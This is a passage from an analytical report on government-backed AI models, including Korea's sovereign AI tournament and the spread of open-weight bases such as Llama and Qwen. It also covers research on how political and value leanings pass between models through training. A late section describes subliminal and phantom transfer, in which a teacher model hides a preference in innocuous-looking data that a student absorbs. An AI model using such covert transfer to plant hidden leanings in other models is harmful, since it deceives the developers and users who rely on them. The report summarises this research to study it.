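South Korea made independence from foreign models a condition of its support, and in January 2026 officials had to decide what counted as independent. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the programme as a tournament. Fifteen consortia applied, and the government chose five. It drops the weakest after each round, which lasts about six months. For the first round, it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from two of the teams, Naver and SK Telecom, for the other three to use. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news and broadcasts that all the teams shared.

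According to Digital Today, the science ministry's guidance required a team to do everything itself, from design to pretraining. A fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify. The guidance did not make clear whether a team could borrow a component or some of the software around the model.

Critics then accused three of the five teams of relying on Chinese work:

- **Upstage.** The start-up faced claims that it had copied GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and had used Zhipu's inference code, the software that runs a finished model. KoreaTechDesk reported that on 2 January its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public session at which he showed training logs and saved intermediate versions of the model as evidence that Upstage had trained it from scratch.
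- **Naver.** The company's model used an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family, complete with its trained parameters. An encoder is a separate network that turns a picture or a sound into numbers that the language model can process. Naver acknowledged this, according to Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*.
- **SK Telecom.** The claim was that it had used inference code linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek.

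The case against Naver began when critics compared the two encoders' parameters and found high cosine similarity, according to Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. Cosine similarity treats each list of parameters as an arrow and measures how nearly the two arrows point the same way. It can mislead because some groups of parameters start at the same value in almost every model, but Naver's admission settled the matter.

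On 15 January, the ministry ruled that Naver's model did not count as sovereign. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said a team had to start with freshly initialized parameters and train them itself, according to a translated transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*. He said that using an outside encoder was common and acceptable in principle, but that Naver had kept Alibaba's parameters "in a frozen state". Naver replied that it had encoders of its own and that Alibaba's played only a small part. Ryu said this explanation arrived after the evaluation was over.

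Upstage and SK Telecom passed. Some evaluators criticized how they had credited other people's work, but the experts broadly agreed that this was an ethical shortcoming, not a technical reason to fail them. NC AI, the games company's team, had come last, so only three of the five teams advanced. Kan and colleagues think Naver had some excuse, because the government clarified the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. For later rounds, the ministry promised more specific standards, with marks that depend on how much of the training a team does itself.

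The ruling makes sense as industrial policy, because Naver would have to replace the image encoder it borrowed if Alibaba changed the licence terms. It is less useful as a guide to whose values a model has. An image encoder has little to do with what a model says about filial duty, and Naver trained its own language model. A team could meet the parameter rule and still distil from a foreign model, which would bring the team's model closer to the foreign model's leanings than a borrowed encoder would. The ministry also asked for training on the team's own data, according to Asia Business Daily, but that data can include text generated by another company's model.

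Few models are independent in every part. According to Lu and colleagues, Apertus uses a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) from the French company Mistral, and OLMo uses one from OpenAI. The choice of tokenizer affects cost and how well a model handles different languages, but probably has little effect on its opinions.

Another of Apertus's borrowings bears more directly on values. The last training stage of the smaller Apertus 1.5 moves the model's answers towards the project's published Swiss charter. Xu and colleagues used a model from Alibaba, a Chinese company, to interpret the charter and criticize those answers. They also tried using Apertus to criticize its own answers. That version followed the charter more closely but lost about 3 percent in mathematics, so they kept Alibaba's model as the critic.

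### The best model loses

The government filled Naver's place with Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees. In June 2025, Motif had released its first model trained from scratch, which had only 2.6 billion parameters. All four teams published new models in July 2026. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the models' scores on the Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks and is run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 47 for Motif's, 37 for Upstage's, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's.

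Kan and colleagues call Motif 3 the best open model from outside China, ahead of those from NVIDIA and the heavily funded American start-up Thinking Machines. They estimate that the computing for it, including experiments, cost about $15 million, and conclude that a competitive open model is within reach of "every major nation state".

The government eliminated Motif a few weeks later. Benchmarks counted for 40 points of 100, expert review for 35 and user tests for 25. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) reported that Motif came first on benchmarks but last on the other two, and finished with 65.8 points. The remaining teams scored between 69.0 and 70.6.

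One explanation is that Motif had tuned its model to the benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorization when the ministry asked (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*). Kan and colleagues instead blame the scoring. The experts judged criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", which favour large companies, and users knew whose model they were testing. The model may also have been less pleasant to use. Motif filed an objection.

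The tournament first widened the field and is now narrowing it. *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026) reports that the three remaining teams will share computing worth about 120 billion won (roughly $80 million) over six months, and that the government will choose two winners early in 2027. This is a sensible way to build a strong national model with limited money, but a poor way to get many different ones. None of the scoring categories the ministry announced covered how a model answers contested questions.

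### How many notable models come from outside industry?

Broader counts show that these projects are unusual. Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, chosen for reasons such as a record benchmark result, heavy citation, wide use or a costly training run. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report, uses this list to count models by type of developer. For 2023 it originally counted 51 notable models from industry, 15 from academia and 21 from collaborations between the two. Government bodies on their own made very few. Industry's share rose from about 60 percent in 2023 to nearly 90 percent in 2024 and more than 90 percent in 2025.

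The same counts show a concentration by country. For 2024 the AI Index attributed 40 notable models to American institutions, 15 to Chinese ones and 3 to European ones.

These figures are only a rough guide to what public compute has achieved. Epoch AI's list favours models that break records or attract attention, so it can omit a competent model for Basque or Romansh. It also classifies models by who developed them, not who funded them. A model from Sarvam or Upstage counts as industry even if a government supplied the chips, and a university's model counts as academic even if a company did. The number of subsidized models could therefore be growing even as industry's share rises. But the rising share does show that academic laboratories are not catching up in the work Epoch AI considers notable.

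### Able to train, but not at the frontier

The clearest result of this spending is that more organizations can now train a large model. Coles and colleagues describe Apertus as a first for academia at the 70-billion-parameter scale, and in about a year Motif went from a very small model to one that beat three much better-known Korean competitors. But some of the subsidized teams already had experience. Kan and colleagues note that Naver, LG and SK Telecom had all pretrained language models before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

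None of the models described here was at the frontier when it came out. Motif 3 came closest, but it was behind the best Chinese open-weight models, which trail the leading American systems. Ryu acknowledged in January that the Korean models still fell short of the top tier.

BLOOM, Apertus and the models from EuroHPC machines are the most likely to have needed the subsidy, because their developers were mostly universities and public centres. OLMo would probably exist without it, since the Allen Institute had released several versions before the NSF made its large award.

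In Korea, the case that public support made the models possible is weakest for SK Telecom and Naver, which had enough chips to rent some to the government. LG, a conglomerate, could have paid for its own chips. Upstage and Motif are more plausible examples. Motif had raised only $17 million from investors, barely more than its model's computing cost, and the ministry had promised it the same support as the other teams even though it joined late. Without the programme, Motif could hardly have trained a model of that quality by July 2026, and it now has to find the money for its next one elsewhere.

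## How far have open-weight releases widened who makes models?

A team that can't afford to train from scratch can adapt an open-weight model instead. Most people who do this publish the results on Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million models, according to Hugging Face (2026).

### What a small team can do with someone else's model

Lu and colleagues describe several ways to adapt an open-weight model. In further pretraining, a team continues token-prediction training on text it chooses, such as Thai newspapers or Swiss statutes. In fine-tuning, which needs much less data, the team trains the model on example replies or preference data.

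Adapting an open-weight model can cost little. By the rule of thumb for training compute, training an 8-billion-parameter model on another 50 billion tokens of Thai takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. That is about 1,700 hours on one chip at the rate assumed earlier, or $3,300 at $2 an hour. Fine-tuning the same model on 100,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each would take a little over three hours and cost about $7. Real projects cost far more, because teams repeat failed runs and pay people to collect text and write replies. But many university departments could afford the computing without a grant.

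A method called LoRA also reduces the memory that fine-tuning needs. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. A matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B (8,192 × 16) and A (16 × 8,192), whose product serves as a correction:

new W = W + BA.

B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, 0.4 percent as many as W, so the job fits on fewer chips.

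Merging models needs no further training. Someone takes two models tuned from the same base, say one for Thai and one for mathematics, and combines their parameters, for example by averaging them. Merging remains a minor technique, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) estimated that merged models made up 1.3 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2025.

Teams that adapt a model usually can't see the data it was trained on. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data accounted for 79 percent of downloads up to 2022, but about 39 percent in 2025. A team may therefore be trying to change a model's leanings without being able to inspect the data behind them.

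### What governments build on

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a Sovereign AI Index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China. To qualify, a project needs material public support and a stated national purpose. The support can be money, computing time or the work of a public institution, so a model in the Index was not necessarily trained on subsidized compute.

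*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) covers 139 projects as of January 2026. Fifty were language-model efforts, and 40 of these disclosed how they were built. Of those 40, 17 built models from scratch, 19 used an existing base model, and 4 did both. The 23 that used a base model reported 36 uses in total, because several used more than one.

| Base | Developer | Disclosed uses |
|---|---|---|
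| Llama | Meta, United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral, France | 7 |
| Gemma | Google, United States | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI, United States | 3 |
| Other | | 1 |

Whisper turns speech into text, so it has little to do with how a chatbot answers contested questions.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. It runs from near 0 (very many tiny suppliers) to 1 (a monopoly). Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated. For these 36 uses, the index is about 0.24, equivalent to about four equal-sized suppliers.

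A team that builds on Llama depends on Meta for the licence and for any successor to the model. It may also start from Meta's choices about what a model should say. Chavez lists Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Taiwan's TAIDE and Greece's Krikri among the models built on Llama, so governments with very different politics have models that began with the same company's parameters.

According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Index had grown to 184 projects by June 2026, about 63 of them involving models. Llama still appeared in 14 projects, now out of 25 with a known base model. CNAS counted 21 from-scratch projects, more than double the number at the end of 2024. But January's figures also come to 21 if the four projects that did both are included, so the number may not have risen in 2026.

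Governments are now adding AI infrastructure much faster than models. Infrastructure made up 80 percent of new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). About two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than Apertus's 70 billion parameters.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) gives a rough picture at best. It relies on public documents and may miss projects that nobody has described in English or in a readily translatable source. Roughly 17 or more of its 63 model projects neither disclose a base model nor are labeled as trained from scratch. If some governments did not disclose a Qwen base because it is Chinese, the figures understate Qwen's share. The Index also counts each project once regardless of size, so OpenEuroLLM, with about 20 partners, counts the same as a fine-tuned model that received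 $250,000 in public funding, the minimum for model projects with a published budget. Some projects have only been announced and may never produce a model.

### Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Latin America

In September 2025, the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI and the Emirati company G42 released K2-Think, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. They built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and Chavez calls it a flagship sovereign model.

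The United Arab Emirates team probably started from Qwen because it was good and free, and because doing so let them concentrate on reasoning. Lack of money was not the reason. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that CNAS has traced, and MBZUAI also trained K2-V2 from scratch. Training for reasoning mostly uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, so it gives a team little occasion to change a model's views on family or politics.

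AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, moved from training its own base models to adapting those released by others. In 2023 it trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It built later versions on Llama, then Gemma, and in late 2025 Qwen. The team could reuse much of its regional text and many of its tests with each new base model, so it depended little on any single supplier, though it still needed some company to keep publishing good models.

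Chavez counts SEA-LION as the only Qwen-based project before 2025 because the Index dates projects by their announcement. The Qwen version came out two years after that announcement, so all of the recorded growth in governments' use of Qwen took place in 2025.

Open weights let institutions across Latin America help make Latam-GPT, but the project did not add to the number of independently trained base models. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinated the work, which built on Meta's Llama. The contributors brought regional text and knowledge that Meta probably lacked, and they could pool their efforts because none of them had to pay for a full pretraining run.

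### What everyone else builds on

Governments are a tiny minority of those who adapt models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face and counted their new derivatives each month. It identified derivatives by a tag that names the base model, and excluded simple format conversions and models with five or fewer downloads.

Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and fell to 11 percent. The share built on Chinese base models rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent, while the share built on European ones fell from a peak of 58 percent to 4 percent. American companies' share is about a quarter, down from more than half when Llama 3 was popular. The February shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 0.5,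 the same concentration as a market with two equal suppliers.

Qwen is therefore far more dominant among developers in general than among governments. Part of the difference arises because CNAS adds up projects announced since December 2022, while Lambert and Brand look at one month at a time. Governments were also moving towards Qwen. Chavez found that in 2025 the Index gained one Qwen-based project every quarter and no Mistral-based projects after February.

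Lambert and Brand's regional shares are weak evidence about publicly trained models. Their European group consists of Mistral's models and Hugging Face's own small models, so it leaves out anything people have built on Apertus or EuroLLM.

The total number of derivatives is very large but hard to interpret. Qwen had more than 113,000 by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. A Hugging Face report from August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, and its ratios imply about 58,000 for Meta. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, but that figure may include models that merely mention Qwen in their tags.

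Many of these uploads are repackaged versions of existing models, with no meaningful change to their values. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, gives 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. People who convert a model, or compress it to use less memory, normally want its answers to stay the same.

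Longpre and colleagues studied 851,000 models of every kind and 2.2 billion downloads from 2020 to 2025. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69 percent in the period up to 2022 to 37 percent in 2025, while the share for individuals with no listed affiliation rose from about 17 to 39 percent. This appears to be strong evidence that open weights have spread model-making to more people.

However, much of the change came from image models. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, hobbyists published thousands of small add-ons for particular artistic styles. The share of downloads going to universities, the group closest to public compute, fell slightly over the period, from 9.6 to 9.2 percent. Concentration among developers fell until 2024, then began to rise as DeepSeek and Qwen grew.

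Longpre and colleagues put China's share of downloads at 17 percent in the year to August 2025, just ahead of the United States at 16 percent. Hugging Face puts China's share at 41 percent over the past year. Differences in method explain at least part of the gap. Longpre and colleagues counted one download per user per day, excluded models more than a year old, and counted unaffiliated makers, who had a third of the total, separately. Both sources report that China has overtaken the United States.

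### Who will supply the next bases?

All this adaptation depends on a few companies continuing to publish their parameters, and in 2026 the two most important suppliers both changed course.

Meta had published its Llama models since February 2023, but in spring 2026 it kept the parameters of its new model, Muse Spark, private. Chavez reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model in its current form was "not suitable for open sourcing". In Meta's safety tests, the model's chemical and biological capabilities had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold before Meta added safeguards.

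Then Meta partly reversed itself. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). In October it published an open-weight version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters and extra safety training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many, but not all, developers use the model for free.

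Alibaba, by contrast, has moved away from open weights. On 3 August it said that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Four days later, *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (TechNode, 2026) reported that Alibaba planned to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earn with its next open-weight model. In November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept its weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

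This may matter less to small teams than it seems, because Qwen's popularity comes from its small models. Lambert and Brand found that in February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had about as many downloads as all the models from six rival developers combined, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Mistral. A revenue share aimed at large commercial users would also not affect most universities.

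Other companies are still releasing large open-weight models, although no one can count on a particular company to continue. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July and promised to publish the weights within days. According to the Atlantic Council, it ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at the time. Mistral's trillion-parameter Large 4 followed in October and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December.

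The strongest of these models are too big for most small teams to adapt. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 70 H100s, and training takes several times more memory. With a few hundred publicly subsidized chips for a few months, a university could fine-tune a model close to the frontier, which it could hardly do on its own machines.

### More makers or more dependence?

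Depending on an open-weight supplier is less risky than depending on a company that sells access over the internet. Rai cites the brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 as an example of export controls. Such a ban can't stop a ministry from running a model it has already downloaded, so Chile can keep using Latam-GPT whatever Meta decides about its next model.

Downloaded models go out of date, though. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Meta's models handled 37 percent of the traffic to the leading open models in January 2025. A year later, none of them was among the ten most used, according to Lambert and Brand's data. A government that wants to keep up must find a new base model every year or two.

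The leading supplier of open-weight models has also changed quickly, from Mistral to Meta to Alibaba in about two years. This eases concerns about lock-in but does less for diversity, because at any given time most new derivatives still start from one or two companies' models.

Open weights have clearly increased the number of people who can alter how an assistant answers, largely without public compute. They have done much less to increase the number of organizations that train base models. Outside the United States and China, that number has grown mainly through government-backed projects, most of which share their models. Chavez found that 43 of the 50 model projects had published their weights or promised to.

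Public compute may therefore contribute more when it is used to train base models that others can adapt than when it pays for another derivative. At least one public base has been adapted this way. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. But translating documents is very different from answering contested questions, and most developers will choose a stronger base if they can get one for free. How much independence they lose depends on how much of the base's values remain after their own training.

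## Where do a model's values come from, and how do they pass to other models?

A team that adapts a downloaded model can inherit the leanings of the company that built it. A team that pretrains from scratch can pick up another company's leanings too, because many teams now use existing models to write or grade some of their training data. Whose leanings a model picks up depends on which stage of training settles its answers to contested questions and who wrote the data for that stage.

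### Pretraining text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the mostly English training text of three open models: OLMo 3, Abu Dhabi's Falcon2 and Pythia, an older research model. They used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Few documents were political. In OLMo 3's main pretraining data, 3.8 percent leaned left and 2.2 percent leaned right, a ratio of 1.77 to 1. The ratio was 2.27 for Falcon2 and 2.55 for Pythia. In a check against news articles, the labelling method missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

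They then compared the documents with the models on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. For the documents, the stance on an issue was

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing),

so 75 documents in favour and 25 against would give 0.5. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, put each one in 72 different ways and sampled 30 answers each time. The two sets of stances had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The OLMo 3 base model, before any post-training, already leaned the same way as the finished versions, though more weakly.

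The correlation is weaker evidence of causation than it looks, because each figure rests on only eight issues and the stances in the pretraining collections correlated with each other at 0.96. A model's stances would therefore resemble those in a collection it was not trained on almost as closely as those in its own training data.

That similarity weakens the case for public compute. Separate groups gathered these collections and filtered them differently, yet the documents leaned the same way on all eight issues. OLMo 3 and the smaller Apertus even share two large datasets. A new developer who wants a model with a different outlook probably needs different text, which a larger computing grant doesn't provide. Collections in Korean or Arabic might differ more, but Ceron and colleagues looked only at English.

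There is better evidence that later training doesn't fully remove a base model's influence. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Reward models are language models retrained to score answers, and developers use them in place of human judges during post-training. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. When one developer trained both kinds on the same preference data, the Llama version's top answer was "Freedom" and the Gemma version's was "Love".

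Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of models on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. With roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, the difference between Llama and Gemma mostly disappeared, but a version built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. The tests used one-word answers, which are a limited measure of values, and examined models that grade answers rather than assistants. But because the training data was identical, the remaining differences are hard to attribute to anything except the base model. The result also means that "lab defaults" differ somewhat between large companies.

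### Fine-tuning sets the stance

In post-training, developers first train a model on example replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and later on preference data, which is called preference optimization. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked a model's stances through both stages.

The researchers fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each one on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and separately on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies. At regular intervals, they asked the model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o labelled every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed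 with 92 percent.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. These shifts reflected the training data, as about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive.

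Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat made models neutral because its replies came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, a university that trains its model on WildChat to follow instructions also teaches it to answer questions about immigration the way an OpenAI chatbot does.

### Why preference data often changes little

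Bhatia and colleagues next applied three preference methods (PPO, DPO and SimPO) to the fine-tuned models, using two popular public datasets. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 13 points, but on climate change, SimPO raised support by 27 points and PPO by 20. They describe the changes as minimal, which understates the climate change results.

The small changes may be a fact about the datasets. DPO, for example, trains a model to increase this quantity:

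log [p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)],

where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer and p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. Suppose both answers favour immigration and the chosen one is simply clearer. The model can then increase the quantity by writing more clearly, and nothing in the pair pushes it to change sides. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in the popular datasets were like this, with answers that differed in length, tone or style but took much the same position.

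To test the explanation, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as better, DPO raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. With a weaker penalty, PPO moved the model further. When they marked the opposing answers as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because SFT had left it unlikely to give such answers.

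The choice of algorithm matters, but a team also needs preference data in which the answers express different values. Asking a thousand Catalans which of two replies they prefer will do little to change a model's values if both replies express the same position on the question at issue.

### How training exaggerates an imbalance

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly controlled the opinions in the training data. They took American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differed. Dividing people by party gave 200 usable questions, by education 156, and by religion 104. They reworded about half of the questions 25 ways each for training. They then built 11 versions of the training data, raising the share of examples that gave the first group's answer from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

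They trained base models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) by five routes:

- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

GRPO has the model produce several answers to a question and reinforces those that score better than the rest. To see which group a trained model resembled, Liu and colleagues counted how many of its answers matched each group's majority answer and calculated an agreement score:

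Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, matching Democrats on 66, Republicans on 22 and neither on 12. Leaving out those 12, its score is 66 / 88 = 0.75, where 0.5 would mean equal agreement with both parties. If 60 percent of its training examples had given the Democratic answer, training would have exaggerated the imbalance by 0.15, an effect Liu and colleagues call amplification.

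All five training routes exaggerated the majority view in the training data when the test questions matched its topics. With 60 percent Democratic examples, SFT alone gave Llama a score of 0.72. On education, a final DPO stage in which 70 percent of the answers came from one group gave a score of 0.97. Routes that ended in GRPO exaggerated less. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the mix in the training data.

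Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the full probabilities, so it isn't just a result of recording only the model's likeliest answer, which would turn a 60 percent chance into 100 percent of responses. A developer who includes a minority's views in proportion to its size may therefore get a model that expresses them much less often than that proportion.

On questions that the training data didn't cover, the models moved in the same direction but less far, and making the mix more lopsided than 70 to 30 had little further effect. A small team's fine-tuning data will cover only some of the topics users raise, and the base model's leanings probably matter more on the rest. Liu and colleagues couldn't measure those leanings because the base models, before this training, chose whichever option came first at least 95 percent of the time.

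### When later training can undo a leaning

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues started with 11 Llama models whose scores ran from 0.00 (entirely Republican answers) to 0.99 and tried to bring each back to 0.5. A second round of SFT worked for all of them, with a mix between 40 and 60 percent. DPO was much less effective. With it, balanced data barely moved the models, and undoing an extreme leaning took a clear majority of opposing examples. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mix of data brought the most lopsided models back to 0.5.

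Teams that download a finished assistant rather than a base model, and want it to express their own public's views, are more likely to succeed with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of those views than with preference data alone. But SFT also exaggerates the mix of views more than most of the other methods do.

A reversed leaning can also be easy to undo. When Liu and colleagues shrank the parameter changes made in the last training stage, models that had gone from Republican to Democratic switched 59 percent of their Democratic answers to Republican ones, compared with 1 percent for models that had been Democratic throughout. The starting leaning here came from supervised fine-tuning, so we can only guess that one acquired in pretraining would resurface the same way.

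### What a teacher's ordinary answers carry

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a leaning can pass to another model through tasks unrelated to opinions. They used pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models trained towards opposite groups as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a standard test of grammar and common sense, 5,000 from the general-knowledge test MMLU and 5,000 school mathematics problems. They then trained smaller student models on the answers to one test at a time and compared the students of opposite teachers on the survey questions. The table gives the average gap between the two sides' agreement scores, in percentage points.

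| Model | Topics in the teachers' opinion training | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (Alibaba) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B (Allen Institute) | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The students moved slightly towards their teachers in every comparison Liu and colleagues report. On the topics in the first column, they picked up 2 to 9 percent of the teachers' gap. These teachers were deliberately extreme, so two ordinary commercial models would presumably produce smaller differences. The OLMo student moved most, although it came from a different developer than the teacher.

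Part of the effect could come from answering habits. On the common-sense test, which had numbered options, some teachers chose "1" 13 percent of the time and others 95 percent. A student that copied this habit would seem to favour whichever group's answers tended to come first in the survey. Liu and colleagues note that the transfer also occurred with lettered options and written-out mathematics, so numbering can't be the whole explanation. But some doubt remains, because the gaps are small and the students had never learned to answer survey questions, which is why Liu and colleagues chose not to score untrained base models.

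### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from data that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, fine-tune the student on the rest and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes picks the cat.

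Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they trained all of a student's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small correction. It also largely vanished when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) confirmed part of this. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest possible LoRA correction named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference.

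Small teams often use LoRA, so the conditions that favour subliminal learning are common among them. A team that adapts an open-weight model by training it on replies written by that same model would be the most exposed. Most experiments have used simple preferences, so it is still unclear whether subliminal learning can pass on something as complex as a political outlook.

For a model pretrained independently, the important question is whether the effect crosses from one model family to another. Cloud and colleagues thought that it needed a shared base model, and several later tests support them:

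- Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to pass on three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen, in both directions, and found no transfer.
- Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in words. A student copy of the same Qwen model got better at counting after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for a control.
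- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between families of small models, but it was rare and weak. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students acquired more of the preference than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14 percent did, typically by 2.5 points.

Liu and colleagues' results conflict with the first two, since all their student models moved a little, including those from other model families. The results fit better with Tang and colleagues' finding of a small effect, though the two teams measured different things.

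The training material may explain some of the disagreement. Worked answers, unlike number lists, contain meaning that a student model from another family can pick up, and MMLU includes questions on morality and politics. Feng and colleagues discuss a related method, phantom transfer, in which a teacher model answers ordinary requests and researchers remove every visible reference to what it favours. This method works across families, and follow-up work found that people and language models could often spot faint hints of the preference in the remaining text.

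A Swiss or Spanish model trained from scratch belongs to a different family from its teacher, so hidden signals in the teacher's outputs probably contribute little to its values. The readable content of those outputs is a bigger concern. Llama and Qwen models acquired GPT-3.5's neutrality through replies that anyone could read.

### Who wrote the training data?

Several independently pretrained models have learned from text that large companies' models wrote or graded. The clearest documented example is EuroLLM, whose largest version was trained on a public supercomputer in Barcelona. *EuroLLM* (2024), *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) and *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describe its training data.

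| Version | Source of the data | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
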